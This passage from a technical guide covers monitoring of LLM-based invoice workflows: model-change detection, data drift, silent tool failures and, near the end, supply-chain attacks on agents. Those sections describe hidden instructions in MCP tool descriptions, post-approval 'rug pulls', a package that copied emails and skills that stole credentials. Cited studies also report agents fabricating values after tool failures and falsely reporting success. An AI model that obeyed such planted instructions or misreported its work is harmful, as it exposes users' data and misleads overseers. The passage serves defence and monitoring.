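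The paper also reports that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests a silent change in the infrastructure as the cause. With so few runs, chance is equally plausible. A model that fails such a test one time in ten will pass five runs in a row 59% of the time.

In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) describe a daily test suite at Yellow.ai, the customer-service software company where they work. The suite replays scripted conversations with simulated tool responses, and a judge model grades the results. Over 21 days, the company tested 35 agents, with an average of 52 test conversations per agent. Seven of the 735 daily runs contained a failure. Chaitanya and Gundakaram treat all seven as drift and report that the system repaired the prompts within a day.

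The paper reports no repeat runs that would rule out ordinary variation. The suites contained about 38,500 individual tests, so one random failure per 5,500 tests would be enough to produce seven alarms. Running each failed test several more times would have helped to distinguish random failures from changes in the model. The system automatically rewrites the prompt after a failure, so a random failure may cause it to replace a prompt that worked with one that has had much less use.

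### Testing whether the model has changed

A probe set measures whether answers are right. Other tests check only whether the model still behaves as before. They don't need invoices or known answers, so they take less work and are often more sensitive.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced an influential test for whether a model has changed. The tester collects several answers to the same prompts on two occasions and counts how many positions differ between each pair of answers. If answers from different occasions differ significantly more than answers from the same occasion, the model has probably changed.

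Chauvin and colleagues developed a much cheaper method in 2025. It uses the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, which some services return. The method repeatedly sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and averages these values. A permutation test then checks whether the averages have changed, by shuffling the old and new results to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. The main limitation is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints (addresses at which providers serve models) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned these probabilities.

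In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues removed this requirement by using border inputs. These are short prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, so that even at temperature zero it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. The tester finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each, then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt.

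Both studies altered small open models and tested how well each method separated altered models from unaltered ones. The score below is the chance that a method ranks an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What it compares | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | Share of right answers | 0.88 | $332 |
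| Model Equality Testing | Text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | First token of answers to five prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from the 2026 study, which used a somewhat different set of models. In that study, Model Equality Testing scored 0.88 at $67 a year when run at temperature zero, so the method can do better than the table suggests. But the newer methods clearly offer more sensitivity for the money.

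Chauvin and colleagues also used probability tracking on 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, that still allows for up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint a year. They contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Using border inputs, the 2026 study found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, including the switch at Together AI.

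Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitoring service that most of them run. It sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content, and adds up the evidence of change from one check to the next. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, different serving software or a quantized model at the next check. A change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. In practice, one host of the model Kimi K2 triggered an alarm at nearly every check, while the model's developer triggered none. Another host, Parasail, confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

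Any of these tests can raise an alarm even when the workflow is processing invoices as accurately as before. For example, new hardware may change the wording of an answer without changing any amounts. The sensible response is to run the probe invoices immediately and compare their accuracy with the baseline. A firm that works only in a chat product usually can't set the temperature or see token probabilities, so it has to rely on the probe invoices alone.

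### Why a stable probe set isn't enough

A probe set can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests, 100 independent probe runs would have had a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server, and a run that did reach one might still have produced the right answer.

Repairs can also make the probe set less useful, because the prompt may come to fit these invoices too closely, as it can in a trial. The firm should keep some cases in reserve and replace any it has used to write new instructions.

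The probe invoices also stay the same while the firm's work changes. They include none from new suppliers, and their stored answers may be out of date. If the accountants renumber the account codes and nobody updates the probe set, a workflow that keeps using the old codes will pass every test while entering the wrong code for each new invoice.

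## Changes in the inputs and in what counts as a right answer

The firm's work will change even if the model never does. Suppliers redesign their invoices, the firm buys different things, and a new tax rule can change the correct entry for the same kind of invoice. To describe such changes, statisticians write x for an input, here an invoice, and y for its right answer, here the correct ledger entry. P(x) describes how often each kind of invoice arrives, and P(y) describes how often each entry is the right one. P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right entry for a given invoice x.

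### Three kinds of shift

Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y|x). For example, several suppliers might adopt new invoicing software that changes how their invoices look but not the correct entry for each. This can raise the error rate even if the workflow handles every layout as well as before. Suppose it makes errors on 1% of invoices with familiar layouts and 11% of those with new ones. The overall error rate is 2% if a tenth of invoices have a new layout, and 6% if half do.

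In label shift, P(y) changes but the documents that belong to each answer look the same as before. Suppose credit notes, which reduce what the firm owes, rise from 2% of documents to 10% after a batch of faulty deliveries. If the workflow gets 30% of credit notes and 1.4% of other documents wrong, its error rate rises from about 2% to 4.3%.

Concept drift is a change in P(y|x). For example, if the tax authority introduces a new tax code for cleaning services, a cleaning company's invoice may be the same as last month's but need a different entry.

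*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) records that some authors call label shift "prior-probability shift", and others call concept drift "concept shift" or "conditional shift".

### What monitoring the inputs can catch

A program can compare the layout, language, length and supplier of recent invoices with those from the baseline period, using the two-sample tests described in a later section. This takes little work because nobody has to determine the right answers.

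Such a monitor can detect covariate shift if it tracks the feature that changed, but it doesn't measure whether the new invoices cause more errors. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) describes a change in P(x) alone as harmless to the model and warns that such a change can trigger false alarms and costly, unnecessary adjustments. The warning is sensible, but the change is harmless only if the workflow handles the new inputs as well as the old ones.

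Label shift is visible only if documents with different right answers also look different. This follows from

P(x) = Σ P(x|y) P(y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Credit notes usually have a distinctive heading, so a monitor that reads headings would notice more of them. But suppose an office supplier starts selling the firm more laptops and fewer toner cartridges. These belong under different account codes, but the supplier, layout and length of the invoices stay the same. A monitor that tracks only those features would miss the change. Counting the codes that the workflow assigns might reveal it, provided the workflow codes the laptops correctly.

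Monitoring inputs can't detect pure concept drift. If the same kinds of invoice keep arriving, any measurement of them will look the same as before, and the monitor will raise only its usual rate of false alarms. The workflow's outputs don't change either, so someone has to compare the entries with what the new rule requires. Some rule changes do show up in the inputs, for instance when suppliers start to print a new tax rate, but the firm can't count on this.

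Random checks may take a while to find the problem. If a new rule affects only foreign-currency invoices, which make up 3% of volume, a daily sample of ten random invoices will include one on only 26% of days. But tax authorities usually announce new rules in advance, and the firm's own accountants decide when to renumber the account codes. The firm can keep a calendar of these dates and check the affected invoices on the first day each change applies.

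### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

A sudden change replaces the old situation at once, as when a new tax rule takes effect on 1 January. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of new market regulations. In a gradual change, old and new cases arrive together for a while and the new ones become more common, as when a large supplier moves its branches to new software one at a time. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) points out that the first new cases are easily mistaken for random noise.

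Slow changes are hard to see from one week to the next. If the error rate climbs steadily from 2% to 6% over 12 weeks, the average number of errors in each week's 500 invoices will rise by fewer than two a week. Chance alone typically moves the weekly count by three or more. The firm should therefore compare each week with the original baseline. By the end of the 12 weeks, there will be about 30 errors a week, compared with 10 at the baseline.

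In a recurring change, an earlier situation returns, often on a regular cycle. Suppose invoices for work that spans two months make up 6% of a month's volume and all arrive on its last three working days, when they are 40 of the 100 invoices received each day. If the workflow gets 10% of these invoices and 1.5% of the others wrong, its error rate is 2% over the month, but 1.5% on ordinary days and 4.9% on the last three.

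A firm that uses the first five days of the month as its baseline will see the error rate more than triple three weeks later and may look for a fault that doesn't exist. If it uses the last three days instead, it will see 4.9% as normal and may miss a real increase on ordinary days.

A baseline of at least a month avoids the worst of this, and the firm can then compare each month end with earlier ones. It can also compare error rates separately for each kind of invoice, since those rates stay at 1.5% and 10% throughout the cycle. Annual events, such as licence renewals and the year-end close, need a longer record, which the firm can build without waiting a year by replaying archived invoices.

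### Evidence that performance changes over time

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known figure on ageing models, reporting degradation in 91% of cases. Each of the 128 cases paired one of four standard prediction methods with one of 32 datasets, which covered weather, airline delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. For each pair, the researchers simulated many deployments. They trained a model on one year of data, tested it on later data, and divided its later error by its error just after training.

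The 91% is therefore the share of combinations in which this ratio tended to rise as the model got older. It doesn't measure how much worse the models became or what share of AI systems in use get worse. The models predicted numbers, and none was a language model, so the figure can't be applied to an invoice workflow.

Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes, but some models still failed suddenly after a long period of good performance. On one dataset, a neural network began to get worse after a year while a simpler model stayed accurate. Changes in the data alone couldn't explain which models would fail. This is another reason not to rely only on monitoring inputs.

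A language model's scores can rise or fall as its inputs change, even if the model stays the same. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested the same two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions dated to different years. On more recent material, both versions did worse at predicting scientific citations but better at answering questions about news.

Thomas and colleagues also tested 19 open models on 12 datasets to see which past scores best predicted the next period's scores. Using only the latest year's score reduced the average prediction error by about a third compared with averaging all earlier years. With monthly scores, the reduction was about a fifth. The firm should therefore give recent checks more weight, but only if they include enough invoices. If each month's sample is small, combining several months may give a better estimate.

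### How a language model differs from a trained classifier

A traditional classifier learns the link between inputs and right answers from one set of examples, and its developer usually has to retrain it when that link changes. A language model is trained on far more varied text, which helps it handle inputs with new layouts. It also takes part of its task from the prompt, so the firm can change a rule by editing a sentence.

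Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with computer-generated Spanish invoices. An older method had achieved 92% precision (the share of extracted values that were right), but only 67% on a layout absent from its training data. Gómez and Sánchez gave two language models three example invoices and tested them on clearly different layouts. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 95% precision and Mistral-small almost 92%. The comparison isn't exact because the old and new methods were tested on different unseen layouts, and both language models are now outdated.

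Layout still affected Gemini's precision, which, without examples in the prompt, ranged from 87% on an invoice with clear tables to 78% on one with dense columns. The researchers attribute this gap largely to the conversion of the PDF into text, which damaged the columns before the text reached the model. A supplier's redesign could therefore cause errors even if the model could read the new layout. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) adds that language models cope fairly well with mild changes in their input but can fail abruptly after severe ones, such as a switch to another language. It is therefore worth checking the first invoice in a new language by hand.

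### Knowledge with a cut-off date

A language model learns facts from text collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cut-off. If the prompt doesn't give the current tax rate, the model may supply one from memory. *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tested such knowledge with 880 questions about amounts, rates and age limits in Norwegian law, each for a stated date. Without looking anything up, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 47% correctly and gave a value from an earlier version of the rule in 6.5% of cases. Nearly all its other answers were also wrong, and most of these contained a number that didn't appear in the rule's recorded history.

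Outdated knowledge therefore explains only part of the problem. In a second test, five models gave outdated answers 17.8 percentage points more often when the rule had changed after their training cut-off. But the newest rules also had more past values, so a wrong guess was more likely to match one by accident. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent different value as outdated, the gap fell to 3.9 points, which could be due to chance. Either way, the firm should supply every rate and threshold instead of relying on the model's memory.

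Supplying only the latest rate can also cause errors. In January, the firm may receive an invoice for work done in December, to which the old rate still applies. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, used 312 questions on German law, including tax law, to test whether models applied outdated law or law that was too new. Without access to the statutes, the models did much worse on rules amended after their cut-off. Web search did not reliably improve results and tended to favour the newest law even when an older version applied. Results improved for every type of question when the software first identified the date of the facts and then retrieved only the version of the law in force on that date.

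### Outdated documents in a retrieval store

Many workflows look up rules in a store of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of having old versions in the store as well. Given one correct passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly and gave wrong or misleading answers to 4%. Adding one outdated passage lowered the share of correct answers to 81% and raised the share of wrong or misleading ones to 15%, even though the prompt included each document's date and told the model to prefer the newest.

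Ranking newer documents higher wasn't enough either. The search still returned an outdated document among its first five results for half the questions, and it found the correct document for 70% of questions, down from 87%. The models date from 2024, so current ones may make fewer of these mistakes, but the firm can easily avoid giving them conflicting versions.

Deleting all the old rates and code lists would cause trouble with the December invoice. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which a store containing only current texts returned the wrong version of a legal provision. The firm should keep the old versions with the dates each applied. An ordinary program can then select the version by date and give the model only that one.

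The workflow's own notes can become outdated too. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed agents' tools without telling them. Agents with stored experience copied their old calls, failed on most tasks and reported success, while agents new to the task mostly succeeded. Telling the agents about the change barely helped. But stored experience did help when the tools' documentation was incomplete, so the firm shouldn't delete all its notes. After every known change, it can again compare runs with and without stored memory.

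### Instructions that get old

A prompt can also go out of date. It may contain an account code that no longer exists or an instruction to hold invoices because of a dispute that ended months ago.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) followed one personal repository for six weeks while three AI agent tools edited it under shared written rules. Outdated documentation was the largest category, with 48 of 118 recorded failures, though 35 of the 48 were found in one day of auditing. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 audited the documentation, it found on average half of the outdated statements already known to be there, and at least 93% of the problems reported in the audits were real. An AI audit is therefore useful for finding old instructions, but a clean result doesn't mean there are none. For account codes, a program can compare every code in the prompt with the ledger's current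 list.

Instructions can also become unnecessary as models improve. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures with and without the rule or check that had fixed each one. Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks, and in three of these the old mistake didn't return without the fix. The fourth still needed an automatic check. The study used one repository and three runs per condition, so the result is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to test whether old rules are still needed. The firm can remove one rule at a time in a test copy and run the probe invoices that rule affects.

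### When the firm changes its own standard

A decision within the firm can change the right answer, even if laws and suppliers stay the same. Suppose the firm has always booked software subscriptions as office costs, and a new finance director wants each one charged to the department that uses it. If these subscriptions make up 4% of invoices, the workflow's error rate rises from 2% to nearly 6% on the day of the decision, although it still books every invoice the same way.

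To check whether the workflow got worse or only the standard changed, the bookkeeper can re-mark a sample of old entries under the new rule. If their error rate is also about 6%, the workflow hasn't got worse. The firm then needs to update the prompt, the probe answers and the baseline together, and record the date. A grader may also become stricter or more lenient without anyone deciding to change the rule, which the section on measuring quality covers.

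Expectations can rise gradually as people get used to a tool. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared earlier and later requests to a chatbot and found, in a small sample, that the later ones were longer and set more requirements for the format of the answer. They suggest this may be a sign of changing expectations. Small models trained only on earlier requests lost 44% of comparisons with models whose training included later ones, and won 37%. The study's headline loss rate of 73% comes mostly from differences between user groups and regions rather than from changes over time.

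The firm may also start using the same output for something riskier, such as paying suppliers automatically from entries that used to feed only internal reports. The workflow's accuracy is unchanged, but the trial that justified running it unattended was designed for a use in which mistakes were less serious.

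## Technical faults that come out as normal-looking output

A workflow can start to make mistakes even when the model, the invoices and the accounting rules stay the same. A scanned page may fail to load, or the supplier list may arrive with half its rows missing. An ordinary program will usually stop if it receives an error message where it expects a number, but a language model can continue from almost any text, so it may write a complete ledger entry from whatever it received.

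### How an error message became a news digest

Wu traced one such case from start to finish. Every night, a job in the personal assistant searched about 290 notes for connections and sent the user a digest.

1. Text collected from the web contained a malformed character.
2. The character interrupted the program that was writing a request to the model, so the request went out incomplete.
3. The server couldn't read it and returned the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
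4. The job printed this error to the channel from which the next step took its data. The next step saved the error as if it were a finding from the notes.
5. The model that wrote the digest received these error messages, with an instruction to find common themes. It wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

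The system had invented the crisis, but every test passed and no alarm went off. Wu calls such a failure "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. The most important repair was a single redirection that sent error messages to a separate channel.

Three other incidents were similar. In one, the system saved an alarm message in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told them to change a security setting on their computer. In another, the model read a list of relevant research papers and announced a software release that had never happened. In the third, a weekly review failed, a simple backup program sent leftover headings as the review, and the status file recorded success, all without a model inventing anything.

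### Wu's record of 22 incidents

The assistant ran on one Mac and had 4,286 automated tests. Wu included every incident between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that affected the live system, went unnoticed for a time while all automatic indicators looked normal, and ended with a full written analysis. Wu sorted the 22 incidents that qualified into five classes by cause.

| Cause | Incidents | Time unnoticed | Example |
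|---|---|---|---|
| The computer behaves differently from what the programmer expected | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Hours to weeks | An invalid character stopped a monitoring program |
| The code relies on a false assumption | 4 | Days | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter |
| An error disappears or loses its explanation | 5 | Hours to days | A used-up quota reached the operator as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
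| A faulty input becomes false content | 4 | Hours to days | The invented crisis |
| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool can't see the fault | 8 | Up to 60 days | Backups to an external disk failed |

The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The backup failure went unnoticed longest, partly because the operating system blocked the diagnostic tools as well as the backup. The tools returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal. Wu found that detection time depended less on the code's complexity than on whether anything checked that part of the system.

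A person reading the output had caught about 70% of the failures, so Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read it. Wu also found that the system's automatic audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have prevented none of them, although it might have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the audit missed the problem because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 kinds of failure from recurring. Automatic checks can therefore catch known faults, but a firm also needs someone to read outputs and look for new ones.

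These figures come from a single system, and one of the two operators who classified its incidents was Claude, the AI system that helped to build the assistant. Claude also helped to write the incident reports and the paper, which is still a draft. Wu chose incidents that automatic tests had missed, so we should expect the tests to have found almost none of them. The shares for how people discovered failures mix the 70% figure with descriptions such as "high" and "rising". Wu discloses these limits and has published the incident reports, which are probably more useful to another firm than the percentages.

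*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up on the same system, describes an attempt to automate some of this reading with a judge model. The new observer had ten silent failures of its own during development.

### When the model reports a fault

A model is much more likely to report a tool failure if the tool returns an explicit error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash by making it look up values such as account balances with a tool that never returned a usable value. With the standard prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool returned an error status. When the status was "ok" but the tool had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45% of answers were dishonest. These answers presented a value the tool hadn't supplied, repeated the unusable text as the answer, or gave a false reason for withholding the value.

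The experiment used simulated tools and mainly one older model, and a related model graded the answers. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) found a similar difference with several models. After a tool returned a plausible but invalid value without an error, agents reused it in 42% of follow-up steps. When a tool reported a failure openly, they never passed on the error message.

### Partial tool responses

A partial tool response looks successful but lacks some of the data. For example, a service might return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then describes them as the full set. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 silent failures across 15 scientific databases and tools. They traced 52 to the tools' APIs and 25 to the wrappers, the code that connects an agent to an API. They searched where documents and code suggested a problem,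 so the count doesn't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs by sending requests with plausible mistakes. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for all records, which in one case was 691 times too large. Of the 14 that could be tested with oversized requests, six returned fewer records than requested and reported no error. Similarly, if the invoice workflow searches the ledger for duplicates and gets back only the first 50 of a supplier's invoices, it may miss a duplicate among the rest.

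In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford gave four models 30 tasks with files, databases and web services, and made tools fail in 2,100 runs. The agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17% of runs overall, in 15% when the tool denied permission and in 38% when it returned partial data. For example, an agent might add up half the rows in a table and report revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38% probably understates the effect of missing data, because the tool's output didn't change in 84 of the 307 runs where the software triggered this fault.

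Sethi and colleagues' truncated results led to dishonest answers only 3.5% of the time with the standard prompt. The difference is probably that their truncation removed the requested value, while Kaynar and colleagues' agents often had enough data left to calculate a plausible answer. In the invoice workflow, a missing total may therefore be less dangerous than a missing second page when the first page has a subtotal. If text recognition lost pages from ten of the day's 100 invoices, and the workflow entered four of those invoices wrongly, its error rate would rise from 2% to nearly 6%.

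More capable models don't necessarily solve this. In Dip and colleagues' main test, a service counted records but ignored or misapplied part of the request. Its response contained no sign of the fault, so only further queries could reveal it. Three GPT-5.6 models reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of these runs.

Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, recommends tracking the partial response rate, which is the share of tool calls that return incomplete data. In Pandey's experiment, this rate rises from 4% to 58% over four stages, while decision accuracy falls only from 87% to 84%. But the experiment simulates 200 tool calls, and Pandey set the accuracy figures rather than measuring them. It therefore illustrates how accuracy could stay high despite the fault, but is not evidence that accuracy would fall so little in practice. The rate is still useful to record. The firm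 can list the fields that every supplier record needs, such as a tax number and a usual account code, and count the records that lack one.

### Keeping error text out of the data

Programs normally have one output channel for results and another for diagnostic messages. Wu's system now checks that every script sends its diagnostic messages to the second channel. A firm that uses ready-made tools can test each one by feeding it a damaged file and inspecting what it passes to the next step. If the text-recognition tool puts "page could not be read" in the field meant for the invoice text, a small program should detect this, mark the run as failed and keep the message from reaching the model.

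The same program should treat empty, redacted and incomplete results as failures, even if the tool reports success. It should also save the original error for whoever has to fix the problem. In Wu's case of the used-up quota, the provider's response gave the cause, but three successive programs shortened it until only a general error remained. Alarm messages also need their own channel to keep them out of the model's conversation history.

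Changing the prompt can provide some extra protection. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer, which lowered the share of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. The firm can have a program check this line and block the entry if the line is missing or contains "FAILED".

Telling agents to report missing data may not work when partial data looks complete. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent values. Wrong answers stated as fact dropped from 17% to 14% overall, but there was no drop when the data was partial, because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing. The firm therefore has to check for missing data itself.

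### Checking the data and skipping the run

Before a run, a program can check whether its data is fresh and complete. For the invoice workflow, it could check that:

- the supplier list has today's date and roughly as many rows as yesterday's
- text recognition returned text for every page of the invoice
- the ledger returned as many records as it reported finding
- the tax rates and account codes cover the invoice date

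Dip and colleagues use arithmetic to test whether a service applies a filter. If N is the number of records returned, then for any conditions A and B,

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose the ledger contains 300 unpaid invoices. Querying it for one supplier's unpaid invoices and then for everyone else's should give two counts that add up to 300. If each count is 300, the ledger is ignoring the supplier filter. This test can give false alarms if some invoices have no supplier recorded or if new ones arrive between queries.

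When a check fails, the software should stop the run rather than leave the decision to the model. Dip and colleagues compared several responses to failed checks on seven openly available models. Without any protection, 74% of answers were wrong. Adding a warning to the suspicious result lowered this only to 70%. Adding the warning and also telling the models they could answer "cannot be determined" lowered it to 18%, though the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the software withheld the suspicious value and accepted only checked counts, 1.7% of answers were wrong.

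This protection works mainly by withholding answers, so the share of correct answers under faults also fell, from 16% to 2%. On six new kinds of fault, the software still gave wrong answers in 24.5% of cases, because some faults passed its checks. The firm needs a person to process skipped invoices, but this usually takes little time. If the checks wrongly stop five good invoices a day and each takes three minutes by hand, that adds 15 minutes of work a day.

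The firm also has to know that a run was skipped. The software company Crisp is planning a scheduling feature that, according to its documentation, will skip a report if required data is missing or out of date, notify the recipients and try again automatically. The invoice workflow could do the same, and pass the invoice to the bookkeeper if the data is still missing by the afternoon.

### Reading answers by field name

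A fault can also occur when another program reads the model's answer. One program in Wu's system assumed that each item in the answer took up exactly three lines. The model occasionally left out a line, which moved every later field up by one place. Users then received messages with a row of separator characters as the title.

In the invoice workflow, suppose the model writes the supplier, date, amount and account code on separate lines, and a program always takes the third line as the amount. If the model omits the date, the program records account code 4200 as an amount of €4,200. To prevent this, the model should label each value with a field name such as "amount" or "account_code". The program should find each value by its name and reject any answer with a required field that is missing or has the wrong type.

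### Finding runs that never happened

A run that never starts produces no wrong entry and often no error. In Wu's system, the operators had built, tested and registered a daily analysis job but had not added it to the computer's schedule. The check for missing jobs recognised only one of two possible warnings, and the installation program could report success when the computer had rejected the new schedule.

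Wu's solution was to compare the list of jobs that should run with the jobs actually on the schedule. The firm should also check that every expected run produced a result. If 100 invoices arrived today, the numbers entered, skipped and failed should add up to 100. If they add up to 97, three invoices are missing. The count of arrivals should come directly from the mailbox, since the workflow's own log won't include an invoice that never started a run.

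This check should report differences without changing anything. An earlier version of Wu's program also corrected the schedule automatically, and a bug made it create a duplicate entry three times.

### Alarms that don't depend on the workflow

Wu also describes a nine-hour outage of the gateway that carried the assistant's messages. Three alarms failed to alert anyone. A quiet-hours setting suppressed the first, the second wrote a warning only to a log, and the third, a restart program, reported success without checking that the gateway worked.

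An alarm should use a route that the failing part can't block. If the invoice workflow sends alarms through the same mail account that receives invoices, an expired password could stop both. A text message sent through a separate service would still arrive. Urgent alarms should also bypass quiet hours.

The monitoring program can stop as well. One of Wu's monitoring programs was down for seven days before anyone noticed. It now updates a file regularly, and an independent job raises an alarm if the file gets too old. The firm can get the same protection from an outside service that alerts the bookkeeper if the workflow doesn't send it a short message every evening.

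### Breaking each check on purpose

A check that always passes may not be working. Wu found 67 automatic checks that had tested nothing for months. Their instructions were in a field with a different name from the one the checking program read, so the program ran an empty instruction without an error and recorded a pass each time. Wu discovered this after deliberately introducing a fault to test a new check, which still passed.

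Wu now requires this kind of test, called sabotage validation, for every new check. The firm can carry it out on a test copy of the workflow:

1. Create the fault that the check should detect.
2. Confirm that the check fails, the run stops and the right person receives the alarm.
3. Remove the fault and confirm that the check passes again.

For example, the bookkeeper could submit an invoice with a blank second page, delete half the rows in the supplier list, or replace the list with last month's version. She could remove the amount from a model's answer to test the program that reads it. To test the check for missing runs, she could turn off the trigger and send an invoice. She could also disconnect the mail account to see whether alarms still get through.

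The firm should repeat these tests whenever it changes a check or the part of the workflow that the check covers. Wu's team also tested the whole system with 16 deliberate faults. Ten recreated past incidents, and six targeted suspected gaps. The system detected all 16 only after the team added checks for gaps that the first attempt had exposed.

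## Components changed on purpose after they were approved

A longer trial is more likely to find accidental faults, because they occur whether or not anyone is watching. But that doesn't hold for deliberate changes, because a tool's developer can keep it harmless while customers test it and alter it once they stop looking. The permissions customers granted usually stay in place, so the altered tool can do everything the harmless one was allowed to do.

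The zero-failure bound applies only to the workflow as it was during the trial, so it gives no protection against components changed on purpose after approval. If an attacker decides when the workflow changes, 3,000 clean runs give no more protection than 299. Models can also sometimes distinguish a test from real use, which weakens any conclusion drawn from observed runs.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

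Many AI workflows reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, such as a mailbox search. It supplies each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema listing the inputs the tool accepts. The user approves the tool, often only once, and the model then reads the description to decide when and how to use it.

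The tool's description therefore acts as part of the model's instructions, although someone outside the firm wrote it. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated the risk with Cursor, a programming agent. Researchers hid instructions in a tool's description, and the agent passed private files to the tool. The confirmation window didn't show the user everything the agent was about to send. In another test, one tool's description made the agent misdirect emails it sent with a different, trusted tool.

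A careful user could find such instructions by reading the full description before approving the tool, but the server can replace the description after approval. Invariant Labs called this a "rug pull". By April 2026, the security vendor PolicyLayer had found no publicly named victim of this attack.

Few products would warn the user that an approved tool had changed. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) examined eight products that use or scan MCP tools, by running them or reading their code or documentation. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asked for approval again when a tool began to accept more inputs. The documentation of the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, didn't mention such a check.

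### The package that copied users' email

In September 2025, someone published postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email and imitated the name of Postmark, a real email delivery company. Postmark says the author built trust over 15 versions, then added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outsider. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also dates the malicious code to version 1.0.16.

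The 15 earlier versions came out over only about two days. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the author uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. A firm that tested the package on the 16th and let it update automatically could have been leaking its mail the next day. Its emails could still have reached the right people with the right content, so checking them for mistakes wouldn't have revealed the copying.

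### Skills that turned malicious in 2026

Agents can also load skills, which are files of written instructions for a particular kind of task. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes malicious copies of real skills that researchers found in summer 2026 on skills.sh, a public registry. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the copies were harmless at first, while installations accumulated. The attackers then added instructions to collect passwords and other credentials.

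The registry displayed more than 1.7 million installations for one family of these skills, though nobody knows how many people lost data. The companies removed the skills from their registries, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users also have to delete the copies they have already installed. A firm can delete them quickly only if it keeps a list of every skill and package its workflow uses.

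An attacker may not have to change the skill itself. In June 2026, the security company AIR published a harmless-looking skill that sent agents to a web page for further instructions, and later replaced the page's content. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill as safe. The demonstration collected only email addresses. By AIR's own count it reached about 26,000 agents, but Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, points out that AIR sells security products.

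The scanners were unlikely to catch this because, as Hoppe explains, review and use happen at different times. A firm should reject any skill that fetches its instructions from elsewhere, or copy the instructions into its own file and remove the link.

### How often ordinary tools change

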